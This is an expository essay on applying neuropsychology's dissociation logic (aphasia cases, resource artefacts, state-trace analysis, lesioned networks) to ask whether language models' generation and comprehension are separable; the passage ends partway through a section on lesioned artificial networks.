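# Using dissociations from neuropsychology to test whether language models understand what they generate

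## Dissociations in patients, and the same question asked of language models

Neuropsychology studies how brain damage changes what people can do. Much of its evidence comes from dissociations, in which a patient loses one ability, for example after a stroke, but keeps another. Researchers infer that the two abilities depend on at least partly separate brain systems. The best-known application is to language. Since the nineteenth century, neurologists have described patients who struggle to speak but seem to follow a conversation, and others who speak easily but follow little of it.

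The same question arises for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They write fluent text, and critics charge that they do so without understanding it. If the critics are right, generation and comprehension, which usually go together in people, might be separable in a model. Generation here means producing text that satisfies a prompt, and comprehension means performance on tests of what a text means. Some researchers have therefore used the neuropsychologists' method to look for dissociations in models. Whether good comprehension scores amount to understanding, the broader trait that such tests are supposed to indicate, is a separate and disputed question.

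### Associations and dissociations

Suppose a clinic tests its patients on speaking and on comprehension, with a maximum of 100 points for each. The scores below are invented.

| Case | Speaking | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Average healthy adult | 96 | 97 |
| Patient 1 | 52 | 55 |
| Patient 2 | 40 | 94 |
| Patient 3 | 92 | 45 |

Patient 1 shows an association, meaning that both abilities are impaired. This is weak evidence for a shared system, because stroke damage follows the blood vessels and can easily destroy two neighbouring systems at once.

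Patient 2 shows a single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired while another is spared, or much less impaired, in the same patient. Speaking may have its own system, or it may simply be the harder task and fail first when a shared system weakens. Patient 3 makes the second explanation harder to accept, because the supposedly easier task is impaired while speaking is spared.

Patients 2 and 3 form a double dissociation, meaning that the first does worse than the second on one task and better on the other. Each comparison is between the two patients' scores on the same test (40 against 92 for speaking, 94 against 45 for comprehension), so nobody has to assume that a point on one test is worth a point on the other. Neuropsychologists have long valued this pattern, though they still argue about how much it proves.

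Researchers need a rule for deciding when the gap between a patient's scores on two tasks is large enough to count as a dissociation. *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia* uses a rule based on healthy controls. In a "classical" dissociation, the patient scores significantly below the controls on only one of the tasks, and the gap between the two scores is larger than expected among controls. In a "strong" dissociation, both scores are below the controls', and the gap is still abnormally large.

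The same data can show both associations and dissociations. *Wernicke’s functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that links language areas at the side and front of the brain. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlate at 0.73, but one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated only 60% of the words, while another named 28% of the pictures and repeated every word. Reporting only the correlation, or only these two patients, would misrepresent the group.

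### Speaking and understanding in people

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, most often a stroke. According to *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), clinicians sort it into types by whether the patient speaks fluently, understands others, and can repeat what others say.

In *Acquired Language Disorders*, Wilson (2025) gives the standard history of the contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. In 1861 Paul Broca described a man with a selective deficit in producing language, and traced it at autopsy to the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region toward the front of the brain. About a decade later Carl Wernicke found that damage further back, in the left temporal cortex, caused poor comprehension and fluent but garbled speech.

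*Dissociation of Algorithmic and Heuristic Processes in Language Comprehension* (Caramazza and Zurif, 1976) describes the two aphasias in more detail. People with Broca's aphasia speak with effort and in telegraphic phrases, dropping articles and leaving verbs uninflected, yet many seem to know what they want to say. People with Wernicke's aphasia produce long, well-articulated speech with varied grammatical constructions, but their nouns are vague or wrong and they convey little information. Together, the two conditions look like a double dissociation between speaking and understanding, and *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives them as the prototypical example.

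The contrast is flawed even in its textbook form. Wernicke's patients still speak fluently, but what they say is often useless. A language model scores well on generation only if its text satisfies the prompt, and by that standard a Wernicke's patient would fail at generation as well as comprehension.

In the 1970s, researchers began to question the Broca's half of the contrast. Until then, many had explained it using the linguists' distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, how that ability shows up on a particular occasion or test. They thought Broca's patients still knew their language and had trouble only in using it to speak. One theory held that speaking was so hard for patients that they left out grammar to save effort.

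Caramazza and Zurif tested whether comprehension is in fact intact in Broca's aphasia. They recruited five men with Broca's aphasia, five with Wernicke's, five with conduction aphasia (fluent speech and fair comprehension, but poor repetition) and five hospital patients without neurological illness. Each man heard 32 sentences and, after each one, chose which of two pictures matched it. Some sentences could be understood from the meanings of the words, without the grammar. In "The apple that the boy is eating is red", for example, only the boy can be doing the eating. Other sentences were reversible. In "The girl that the boy is tickling is happy", either child could be tickling the other, and only the grammar shows who is tickling whom.

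When the wrong picture showed the two participants with their roles swapped, the Broca's patients chose correctly about 90% of the time if the meanings of the words alone gave the answer, but performed at chance if they did not. Caramazza and Zurif concluded that these patients were as impaired in comprehension as in production, and that the comprehension problem had gone unnoticed because ordinary conversation contains so many clues.

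The result is elegant but rests on little data. Each man heard only two sentences of each type paired with a swapped picture, so each group gave only ten such answers per type. The conduction patients failed in the same way as the Broca's patients, although their own speech was grammatically varied. That is odd if one broken grammatical mechanism explains both the speech and the comprehension of the Broca's group. The Wernicke's patients did rather well, probably because only mild and untypical cases could follow the instructions, so the experiment did not provide a usable second half of a double dissociation.

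Later work found the connection between speech and comprehension in a different group of patients. Matchin, den Ouden and colleagues (2023) recount in *Grammatical Parallelism in Aphasia* that studies in the 1980s found people with Broca's aphasia could mostly still judge whether a sentence was grammatical. They then compared brain damage with symptoms in much larger groups, with 53 patients rated for speech errors and overlapping groups of 130 and 218 tested on comprehension of syntax. Poor syntactic comprehension was associated with paragrammatism, in which fluent speakers distort grammar without stripping it down, but not with the telegraphic speech typical of Broca's aphasia. Both paragrammatism and the comprehension deficit were associated with damage in the temporal lobe. So the textbook was partly right about Broca's patients, but in patients with paragrammatism, the grammatical problems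 in speaking and understanding seem to share a cause.

Brain imaging in healthy people more strongly favours the view that production and comprehension share a system. Hu, Small and colleagues (2022), in *Precision fMRI reveals that the language-selective network supports both phrase-structure building*, scanned 41 adults across three experiments. They located each person's language areas with a reading task, then had participants describe pictured events aloud or by typing. Producing sentences engaged the entire network identified by the reading task. No region inside or outside that network was selective for building phrases in production rather than comprehension, though every language region responded more strongly in production. A separate network handles articulation, the planning and execution of speech movements, and Hu and colleagues link Broca's original report to that network.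 A text-only model has no such movements to plan, so this part of the classic deficit has no obvious counterpart in it.

A review by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), *The language network as a natural kind*, likewise describes a single core network that people use both to interpret messages and to generate them. Matchin and Wood (2020), however, argue in *Syntax-Sensitive Regions of the Posterior Inferior Frontal Gyrus* that production and perception recruit the frontal and temporal parts of the network differently. Few experiments have compared the two directly, and scans show which areas are active during a task but not which ones the task needs. Still, the human evidence seems to fit best with a common core whose regions contribute somewhat differently to each, rather than with separate centres for speaking and understanding.

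The patient categories are also questionable. *A data-driven approach to post-stroke aphasia classification and lesion-based prediction* (Landrigan, Zhang and Mirman, 2021) used an algorithm to group 226 stroke patients by their scores on 20 measures. Almost all of them fell into three clusters: mild cases, people who mainly had trouble with speech sounds, and people who mainly had trouble with meaning. The Broca's patients were spread across all three (18, 16 and 22), while the Wernicke's patients were mostly divided between the two severe clusters (14 and 10), with one among the mild cases. However, none of the 20 measures scored connected speech on its own, so the analysis had little chance of separating fluent from halting speakers. The paper also cites a finding that the two main English-language test batteries give the same diagnosis only 27% of the time.

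Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, state that the subtypes "are not natural kinds", meaning that the labels do not mark real divisions in nature as the names of the chemical elements do. Wilson makes a similar point more mildly. Strikingly selective deficits exist and have taught researchers a great deal, but most patients have a mixture of problems. Some work on models still uses the textbook contrast between Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), for instance, looks for both patterns in damaged models, but a match can be no more reliable than the human category it is based on.

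### The closest human parallel

Transcortical sensory aphasia is closer than Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia to what critics say of language models, that they produce fluent, sensible text without understanding it. Broca's patients lack fluency, and Wernicke's patients do not make enough sense. *Language and language disorders* defines transcortical sensory aphasia as impaired comprehension with relatively spared repetition, so a patient can repeat a sentence correctly without full access to its meaning. The condition is rarer than the other two, and only six of the 226 patients in Landrigan and colleagues' sample had the diagnosis.

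*Progressive transcortical sensory aphasia and progressive ideational apraxia* describes a system engineer who began making mistakes at work around the age of 50 because he could not understand exactly what his manager told him. Two years later, doctors found his grammar, articulation and repetition intact, and he could repeat sentences of up to six phrases. But his conversation was hesitant, with many pauses to search for words.

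The hesitation shows where the parallel ends. Repeating a sentence requires remembering its form for a few seconds, whereas a language model asked to summarise a contract or continue a story has to compose new sentences and keep them relevant. Transcortical sensory aphasia shows that well-formed speech can survive a loss of comprehension when someone else provides the words, but not that a speaker in that state could sustain a long, sensible and original answer.

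### How a decoder-only model reads and writes

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.2-1B, a small model in Roll and colleagues' study, has 16 layers.

Each layer does two jobs. Its attention heads (32 per layer in that model) carry information between positions in the text: at each token, a head computes which earlier tokens are relevant and copies something from them. The feed-forward part of the layer then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to the running list for that token, and the next layer takes over from there. After the last layer the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

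*P*(next token | all tokens so far)

A sampling program picks a token, often the most probable one, and appends it to the text. The model then processes the extended text to compute the next probabilities, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete.

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in huge quantities of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*). Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text.

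A decoder-only model has no parts designed separately for reading and writing. The original transformer had an encoder, a stack of layers reserved for the input, but a decoder-only model uses the same layers to process the user's question and its own half-finished reply. Even a multiple-choice comprehension test ends in a next-token prediction, because researchers typically check which of "A", "B", "C" or "D" the model gives the highest probability. Comprehension scores therefore always depend on some output, and the model can't generate text without processing what came before. Training may still have concentrated the two jobs in different heads or layers, but the architecture alone can't show whether it has.

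### Stand-ins for brain damage

Ablation is the nearest equivalent of a stroke in a language model. The researcher disables part of a trained model, for example by setting chosen weights or activations to zero, and measures what changes. Unlike a neurologist, the researcher can compare the damaged model with the intact one, and can damage fresh copies in as many places as computing time allows. Several groups have used ablation to look for aphasia-like symptoms in models.

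Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on chosen examples, which changes its weights. Researchers typically use it to strengthen one of two abilities and then check whether the other changes too, so it resembles teaching more than the brain damage caused by a stroke.

In a task contrast, the researcher gives the same unaltered model a generation task and a comprehension task on matched material and compares the scores. Because the model has not been damaged, there is no earlier, healthier score to compare with a poor one, and "impaired" can only mean worse than people, other models or expectations. The nearest human counterpart is a healthy volunteer who takes two tests. Most adults recognise many words that they would never produce in conversation, and few people would infer from this alone that adults have two separate mental vocabularies.

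## What a double dissociation can and cannot prove

In 1825 the physician Bouillaud wrote that two activities are functionally separate if damage can disrupt each without the other, as Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) recount in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber named this pattern the double dissociation in 1955. Davies (2010) reconstructs Teuber's argument in *Double Dissociation*. Damage to the temporal lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. If the same damage spares discrimination by touch, the temporal lobes may serve vision in particular, or both senses may depend on them and sight may be more easily disrupted. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could still tell things apart by sight but not by touch.

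The method had an early success with memory. In the 1960s the dominant theory was that information reaches long-term memory by way of short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this theory well. After surgery on both temporal lobes, he could not store new events but could still repeat six digits in order. Another patient, KF, did not fit it. After a head injury, he could recall only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned pairs of words normally. When the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice heard of KF from a colleague, Elizabeth Warrington, he told her that such a patient was "theoretically impossible". According to Davies, the two cases together moved opinion towards the view that there is a second route into long-term memory.

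KF's scores were such strong evidence because the old theory ruled them out. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, is sceptical of the general inference but accepts that even a single dissociation can be powerful evidence if a whole class of theories cannot reproduce it. The dispute is over cases where the theories are less definite, as they usually are, and researchers rely on the pattern of scores alone.

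### Resource artefacts

Shallice's *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure* (1988) warns that a single dissociation may not reflect separate systems. A brain-damaged patient may read common words but not rare ones simply because rare words are harder. Shallice calls this pattern a resource artefact, meaning a dissociation that arises because one task demands more of a shared system than the other.

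A "resource" is whatever the shared system has less of after damage, such as working memory or attention. The argument needs only one assumption about it, that more of the resource never makes either task worse. Suppose patients 1 and 2 have amounts *r*₁ and *r*₂ left, and let *A*(*r*) and *B*(*r*) be the scores on the two tasks. Then no two patients can show a true crossover:

1. If patient 1 beats patient 2 on task A, then *A*(*r*₁) > *A*(*r*₂), so *r*₁ > *r*₂.
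2. It follows that *B*(*r*₁) ≥ *B*(*r*₂), so patient 2 cannot beat patient 1 on task B.

The proof holds no matter how hard the tasks are or how unevenly their scores decline. If two patients' scores do cross over, at least one of its premises is false, and the obvious one to doubt is the assumption of a single shared resource.

Neuropsychologists have sometimes accepted a weaker pattern, in which each patient is better at a different task. Bates and colleagues show how a single resource can produce this pattern. They imagine one patient with 75% of normal capacity and another with 30%. Scores on task A fall in proportion to capacity. Scores on task B barely change until about 30% of capacity is lost, then drop steeply. The scores below are invented to match those curves.

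| Case | Capacity left | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | 75% | 75 | 98 |
| Patient 2 | 30% | 30 | 10 |

Patient 1 is better at task B than task A, and patient 2 is better at A than B. But patient 1 beats patient 2 on both tasks, and the two differ only in how much they have lost. Their results look like a double dissociation only because we compare each patient's score on one test with their score on the other. A harder version of task B that lowered patient 1's score by 30 points would make that patient score worse on B than on A, with no change in the patient's brain. Two language models of different sizes could easily produce the same pattern of scores.

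Davies explains that requiring each patient to score in the normal range on one task does not quite solve the problem. Suppose that 90 is the lowest normal score on both tasks. One patient scores 91 on A and 60 on B, and another scores 89 on A and 99 on B. Each is normal on one task and impaired on the other. But the patients differ by only two points on task A, which could be noise, and the second may have the milder injury. The difference between the patients needs to be statistically reliable on both tasks.

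### When one process helps one task and harms the other

The crossover proof assumes that both tasks benefit from the same resource, but some processes help one task and harm another. A language model's tendency to write at length could raise its marks for essays and lower its marks on a test that accepts only a single letter. A terse model might score 40 on essays and 90 on the letter test, while a wordy one scores 85 and 50. These scores form a perfect crossover even though the models differ only in how much they tend to write.

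Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, argue for this reason that a single process can mimic even a double dissociation. They propose a stronger test, the reversed association. It requires the two scores to rise together between some conditions and to move in opposite directions between others. Three conditions are enough:

| Condition | Task A | Task B |
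|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 |
| 3 | 80 | 50 |

Suppose one process drives both tasks, and that each score either never falls or never rises as the process strengthens. The scores on task A then put the conditions in the order 1, 2, 3 along the process, or in exactly the reverse order. In either order, the score on task B goes up and then comes down, which contradicts the assumption. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, set out the general proof using calculus. If *p* is the strength of the process, then

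d*B*/d*A* = (d*B*/d*p*) × (d*p*/d*A*)

Neither factor on the right ever changes sign, so the slope of B against A cannot change sign either.

Healthy people can supply the third condition. In the previous section's invented clinic scores, patient 2, patient 3 and the average healthy adult scored 40, 92 and 96 for speaking, and 94, 45 and 97 for comprehension. Speaking scores rise across the three, while comprehension scores fall and then rise. This pattern is called a reversed association, and no trade-off along a single process can produce it.

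However, the result depends on the smallest gaps in the table. If patient 3 spoke exactly as well as healthy people and patient 2 understood exactly as well as they did, a single process could explain the scores. Healthy people would have a moderate amount of this process and get the maximum score on both tests, while one patient would have too little of it and the other too much. A perfectly spared ability can therefore leave more room for a trade-off than a slightly impaired one.

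### What "more than one process" means

Dunn and Kirsner thought that a reversed association could appear only if the underlying processes were functionally independent. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counterexample in which a second process weakens as the first strengthens, so that *p*₂ = −*p*₁², and the score on task A is the sum of the two. That score is *p*₁ − *p*₁², which rises until *p*₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. If the score on task B depends only on *p*₁ and rises with it, the two tasks show a reversed association even though the first process completely determines the second.

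Psychologists now usually run this kind of test as a state-trace analysis. They plot scores on one task against scores on the other across many conditions, and check whether a single curve that only rises or only falls can pass through all the points. If it can't, they reject the idea that both scores depend in a simple way on one underlying quantity.

Yeates, Wills and colleagues (2014), in *State-Trace Analysis*, tried the method on artificial networks whose workings they knew. They trained copies of a simple recurrent network, which feeds its previous internal state back in as an input, to predict two kinds of sequence. The copies differed in design only in their learning rate, which was 0.15 for some and 0.4 for others. The plot nevertheless showed two separate curves, the usual sign of more than one process. When the learning rate was varied in the same way in a simpler network with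 one trainable layer, the plot showed a single curve.

Yeates and colleagues had expected one curve from both networks. They concluded that the method can detect different processes, such as learning in different layers, inside what most people would call one system. Ashby and Bamber (2022) show a sharper form of this difficulty, using a standard model of how people sort objects into categories. They varied only the weight given to one feature of the objects, and the resulting curve bent back on itself. So even a clear violation of the test need not mean two systems, because a single varying quantity may help a task up to a point and harm it after that.

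The test is still strict, and many well-known results fail it. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, reanalysed experiments cited as evidence for two kinds of reasoning, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. The original analyses looked for manipulations, such as time pressure, that affected one task more than another. That method assumes that equal changes in the mind produce equal changes in the score, which is unlikely when scores have a floor and a ceiling. Stephens and colleagues dropped the assumption and ran 16 state-trace tests. Most of the original papers did not report how widely scores varied, so the results depend on a guess at that variability. Six of the 16 tests were significant with a low guess, and none were with higher guesses.

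Failing to reject a single process does not show that there is only one, particularly when the data are averages from a few conditions. But these experiments are the human counterpart of comparing a language model's performance on two tasks. If the interpretation is this fragile in psychology, we should be at least as suspicious when interpreting a gap between two benchmark scores.

### Shared machinery

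Chater objects that even if a study finds a reliable crossover and rules out a trade-off, the two tasks could still share almost all their components. Each task might use one tiny component that the other does not, and damage to either component would then produce an arbitrarily extreme double dissociation. For example, one person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns. A scientist who knew nothing of anatomy might wrongly infer that people digest the two foods with separate digestive systems.

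A double dissociation can occur even when both tasks use all the same components. Chater imagines one athlete whose blisters ruin his javelin throwing but not his shot putting, and another with the opposite problem. Both events use the whole hand but press on different parts of it. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, makes the same point with two modules, or semi-independent components, that both take part in recognising rectangles and ovals. The crossover proof does not apply here because it covers only tasks that share a single resource. If task A needs 80% of module 1 and 20% of module 2, and task B needs the reverse, then losing half of module 1 stops only A and losing half of module 2 stops only B.

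Chater adds a case in which damage reveals a back-up strategy instead of a difference in normal use. People normally stand and use their right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone who injures their right hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write with it. Someone who injures their legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit. The abilities dissociate in both directions, although a healthy person uses the same limbs for both.

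These cases limit what a researcher can claim, but I think it is still useful to find that two tasks depend on different parts of a system. A crossover cannot show how much the tasks share, so it does not justify the term "separate systems", which suggests that they share little.

Glymour also asked, more generally, which designs of the mind researchers could work out from the abilities that patients keep and lose, if they could study as many patients as they liked. He began with the generous assumptions that all healthy people have the same design, that damage only deletes parts of it, that losing a part abolishes every ability that uses it, and that every possible pattern of damage eventually turns up in some patient.

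Under those assumptions, the data can rule out some designs. Suppose people can respond to heard or written words, either aloud or in writing, which gives four abilities. If all four depend on one central module, no patient can lose only the ability to respond aloud to heard words. A patient who can still respond in writing to heard words and aloud to written ones must have working hearing, speech and central processing, which are all the missing ability requires. A single patient with only that deficit would therefore rule out the design. But the data cannot distinguish between some other designs. For example, two modules that always work one after the other would produce the same pattern of deficits as one module.

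Glymour then let damage be partial, so that the most demanding ability fails first. Partial damage to the central module can now produce the supposedly impossible patient, provided that responding aloud to heard words demands the most of that module. Researchers then cannot tell even simple designs apart unless they know which tasks demand most of which parts. Glymour thought the field could still be worthwhile, but that its arguments would depend almost entirely on good evidence about those demands. This is a sensible conclusion, though such evidence is hard to get from people.

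### Choosing the patients

Another objection concerns which patients researchers count as evidence. Van Orden, Pennington and Stone (2001), in *What do double dissociations prove?*, examined a textbook double dissociation in reading and argued that the search for dissociations assumes from the start that the mind has modules. Researchers look for "pure" cases, people who have lost one module and nothing else, but have no fixed criteria for purity. They can therefore set aside an inconvenient patient as impure, and those with rival theories keep looking for purer cases. Goldberg, in *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, likewise calls inference from strong dissociations circular.

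The objection is strong against any theory used to decide which patients count, but weaker against the crossover itself, which does not require pure cases. Two patients who each have several impairments can still cross over on a pair of tests, and the same proof applies. But if a researcher picks the two most striking people out of hundreds, the crossover could be due to chance.

Bates and colleagues calculated how often dissociations should turn up by chance. If two scores are unrelated and normally distributed, half of all patients will be above average on one and below average on the other. About 3% will be at least one standard deviation above average on the first test and at least one below on the second, and another 3% will show the reverse. A large clinic will therefore almost always have a pair of patients who seem to show a double dissociation, even if only by chance.

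Most scores are correlated, however, which changes what counts as unusual. Bates and colleagues tested this on stroke patients in Rome. Scores for naming objects and naming actions correlated at 0.84 in 157 patients. Only 20 patients were above average on one and below average on the other, compared with about 79 expected if the scores were unrelated, and nobody met the stricter criterion. Scores for understanding and repeating sentences correlated at 0.35 in 130 patients. Of these, 46 were above average on one and below average on the other, compared with 65 expected, and three met the stricter criterion.

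A short calculation shows why a fixed cut-off misleads. If both scores are in standard deviations and their correlation is *r*, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

√(2(1 − *r*))

For the two naming tests, the standard deviation of the difference between scores is about 0.57, so a gap of one unit should occur in about 8% of patients. For understanding and repeating sentences it is about 1.14, so about 38% of patients should have a gap that large. When Bates and colleagues took the correlation into account and looked for the most unusual tenth of patients, they found ten on the naming tests, all of whom the stricter criterion had missed.

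Unreliable tests correlate poorly with other tests, so they produce more apparent dissociations than reliable ones do. Healthy people are also often a poor comparison group, because they get nearly everything right and their scores barely vary. Bates and colleagues prefer to compare a patient with a large sample of other patients at risk of the same kind of disorder.

### What damage leaves intact

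Even a flawless dissociation in patients is of little use without assumptions connecting damaged brains to healthy ones. Davies sets out those Alfonso Caramazza made explicit in the 1980s. The first, universality, is that all healthy people have the same basic mental design, although some parts may work better in one person than another. Without this assumption, two patients might differ because their minds had different designs before the damage.

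The second assumption is subtractivity, which Caramazza called transparency. It holds that damage can remove or weaken parts of the system but can't add new ones, and that the remaining parts keep working as before, as far as they can without the missing piece. Max Coltheart, one of the founders of cognitive neuropsychology, defends the assumption in roughly these terms. It allows patients to find a new way to do an old task, provided they use parts they already had.

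Subtractivity, the assumption that the undamaged parts keep working as they did before, is the easier of the two to doubt. Farah (1994) criticises it in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*. If the parts of the brain constantly influence one another, damage to one may change how others behave, so a symptom may not show what the damaged part used to do.

Caramazza also argued against averaging the scores of patients with the same diagnosis, because they may have damage to different parts. This is another reason to be careful with clinical labels such as Broca's aphasia. Averages over many damaged models also need care, because they can show a pattern that no single model has.

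### Evidence instead of proof

These objections show that a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate systems. Davies replies that neuropsychologists never needed it to. A single counterexample refutes the inference if it is read as deductive, as a rule of logic. But it can also be read as abductive, an inference to the best explanation like those in the rest of science, where researchers list the possible explanations and ask which best accounts for everything they know.

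Davies had trouble finding neuropsychologists who clearly endorse the deductive reading. Teuber wrote in 1955 that "conclusive proof" required a double dissociation. But Lawrence Weiskrantz pointed out the logical gap in 1968, and later called the inference "a pragmatic argument, but no less valuable for that". Shallice complained in 1988 that people had begun to treat the inference almost as a matter of logic. Coltheart describes it as an inference to the best explanation.

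The abductive reading can be put in numbers. Let DD stand for the finding of a double dissociation. Bayes' theorem gives

P(two systems | DD) / P(one system | DD) = [P(DD | two systems) / P(DD | one system)] × [P(two systems) / P(one system)]

The last term is how plausible the two theories were beforehand, and the term in square brackets is how much the evidence should change that judgement.

Davies uses the example of a simplified brain with only two locations, in which one shared system would give a double dissociation in one pair of patients in 1,000. If there are instead two separate systems and both are spread over the whole brain, the probability is again 0.001. If each system has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the patients' injuries are in different places and zero when they are in the same place, which averages to 0.05. If these two layouts are equally likely, the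 probability of a double dissociation given two systems is (0.001 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.0255. A double dissociation is therefore 25.5 times as likely with two systems as with one.

If brain scans show that the injuries are in different places, the ratio rises to 50.5. Coltheart has long denied that facts about the brain can decide between theories of the mind, and this example is Davies's answer to him. The example works only if each system is in the same place in both patients. If the locations are as likely to be swapped as not, the scans add nothing and the ratio stays at 25.5.

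I think Davies is right about the logic, but the numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how often a single system would produce a double dissociation. Nobody can measure that in patients, though damaging artificial networks on purpose is one way to estimate it. A sceptic who starts out thinking one system is 100 times as likely as two should still think it about four times as likely after seeing evidence that favours two systems by a likelihood ratio of 25.5. The best explanation is also only the best one anybody has thought of. For language models, the candidates have to include dull possibilities, such as the format of the answers.

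### Conditions for a study of models

Given this dispute, a study should meet certain conditions before anyone concludes that generation and comprehension are separable in a language model.

1. Two cases cross over on the same tests. One model that writes well and answers questions badly is not enough. There must be a second model, or a differently damaged copy of the first, that is worse at generation and better at comprehension, and both differences must be larger than the noise between runs.

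2. A third case rules out a trade-off. The undamaged model is the obvious candidate, and it should score reliably higher than each damaged copy on both tests. Otherwise a single change, such as longer answers, might help one score and hurt the other.

3. The researchers know what the tasks demand. They should match the material and answer format as closely as they can, vary the difficulty of each task, and check that the pattern remains. Scores close to perfect or to random guessing tell them very little.

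4. Chance and selection cannot explain the gap. The researchers should choose their cases and criteria before seeing the results, report the failures, and compare the gap with those in a suitable reference group. For an ablation study, that could be many random ablations of the same size.

5. The comparison respects universality and subtractivity, or the researchers say where it does not. Copies of one model start out identical, so they satisfy universality better than any two patients could, while models with different training may not satisfy it at all. Ablation only removes things, but the later layers then receive inputs unlike those they met in training and may not work as before. Fine-tuning can add abilities as well as weaken them, so it is not subtractive.

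6. The conclusion is no bigger than the evidence. A crossover that meets the other conditions supports the claim that some part of the model matters more for generation and some other part matters more for comprehension. To call these separate systems, researchers would also have to show how much of the model both tasks use.

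## Lesions to artificial systems whose structure is known

Nobody knows the full design of the human mind, so researchers cannot directly check whether a double dissociation in patients has led to the right conclusion. They can test this kind of inference on systems they understand completely. They damage an artificial network or an electronic circuit, record which abilities fail, and compare the structure a neuropsychologist would infer with the real one.

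Inferring modules from dissociations can go wrong in two ways. Two abilities can dissociate even though neither has its own module, and a system can have modules that don't show up as dissociations between the tasks the researcher happens to use.

### Dissociations without modules

Deep dyslexia is a reading disorder that follows brain damage. People who have it make errors of meaning, such as reading RIVER aloud as "ocean". Most also confuse words that look alike, such as SCANDAL and "sandals", and read concrete words better than abstract ones. In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice reproduced this mixture of errors in a small network. *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes and extends their work.

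The 1991 network had 28 units for letters, 40 intermediate units, and 68 units for features of meaning such as "has-legs" or "found-on-farms". Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units over several cycles, pulling a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word. Hinton and Shallice trained the network on 40 short words, then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights. Almost every kind of lesion produced both visual errors and errors of meaning more often than chance. A single lesion could therefore cause both in the network, whereas some neuropsychologists had supposed that patients show both because a stroke happens to damage several neighbouring systems.

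To study concrete and abstract words, Plaut and Shallice trained a new network on 20 pairs of words that differ by one letter, such as TART (concrete) and TACT (abstract). They gave the concrete words an average of 18.2 features of meaning and the abstract words 4.7, on the theory that concrete words have richer meanings. A second stage turned meanings into speech sounds. They then removed random connections from one part of the network at a time, repeating each lesion 50 times. The table gives the average percentage of words the network read correctly.

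| Damage | Concrete words | Abstract words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 20% of connections from letters to intermediate units | 52.7 | 25.4 |
| 70% of connections from meaning units to clean-up units | 28.4 | 42.7 |

This is a true crossover, and the undamaged network does best on both kinds of word, which rules out a simple trade-off. The scores resemble those of two patients, PW, who read 67% of concrete words and 13% of abstract ones, and CAV, who read 36% and 55%. Plaut and Shallice know of no other patient with CAV's pattern, so the human evidence for the comparison is limited.

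All the words in this network use the same units, though a neuropsychologist might infer from the effects of damage that concrete and abstract words have separate modules. The network has a direct route from letters to meanings and a clean-up loop that corrects the result. Concrete words have many features, so they activate the clean-up units strongly. Abstract words have few features and depend more on the direct route. Damage to the direct route therefore hurts abstract words most, because the loop can still repair many of the concrete ones. Severe damage to the loop hurts concrete words most, but milder damage there makes no reliable difference between the two kinds of word.

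Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used this work to argue that a double dissociation does not require modules. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two damaged parts clearly do different jobs. That seems right. The lesions correctly show that one part of the network matters more for abstract words and another for concrete words, but it would be a mistake to name the parts after those kinds of words.

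Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried a simpler design, in which letters connect directly to meanings and the meaning units connect to one another. They trained ten networks from different starting weights, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10% and 80% of either the letter-to-meaning connections or the connections among meaning units. Removing letter-to-meaning connections usually impaired performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Removing connections among meaning units impaired performance on concrete words more.

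Malharin and colleagues count the mixed results from the first set of connections as a double dissociation, but their criterion is loose. They measured how far each network's output was from the correct pattern, and treated a deficit as selective if that distance was larger for one kind of word. This is the weaker, within-case comparison criticised in the previous section.

Another network has no specialised parts at all. Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed it to draw spirals and loops by calculating each point from the two before it:

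*x*(*n*+1) = λ · *x*(*n*) · (1 − *x*(*n*−1))

The network draws a spiral if λ is below 2 and a loop if λ is above 2. Suppose the intact network uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Because many units share each step of the calculation, losing some connections in effect multiplies λ by a constant. If the damage removes mostly excitatory connections, the constant might be 0.95. The value for loops then falls to about 1.95, and the network draws a spiral instead. If the damage removes mostly inhibitory connections, the constant might be 1.05, and spirals turn into loops.

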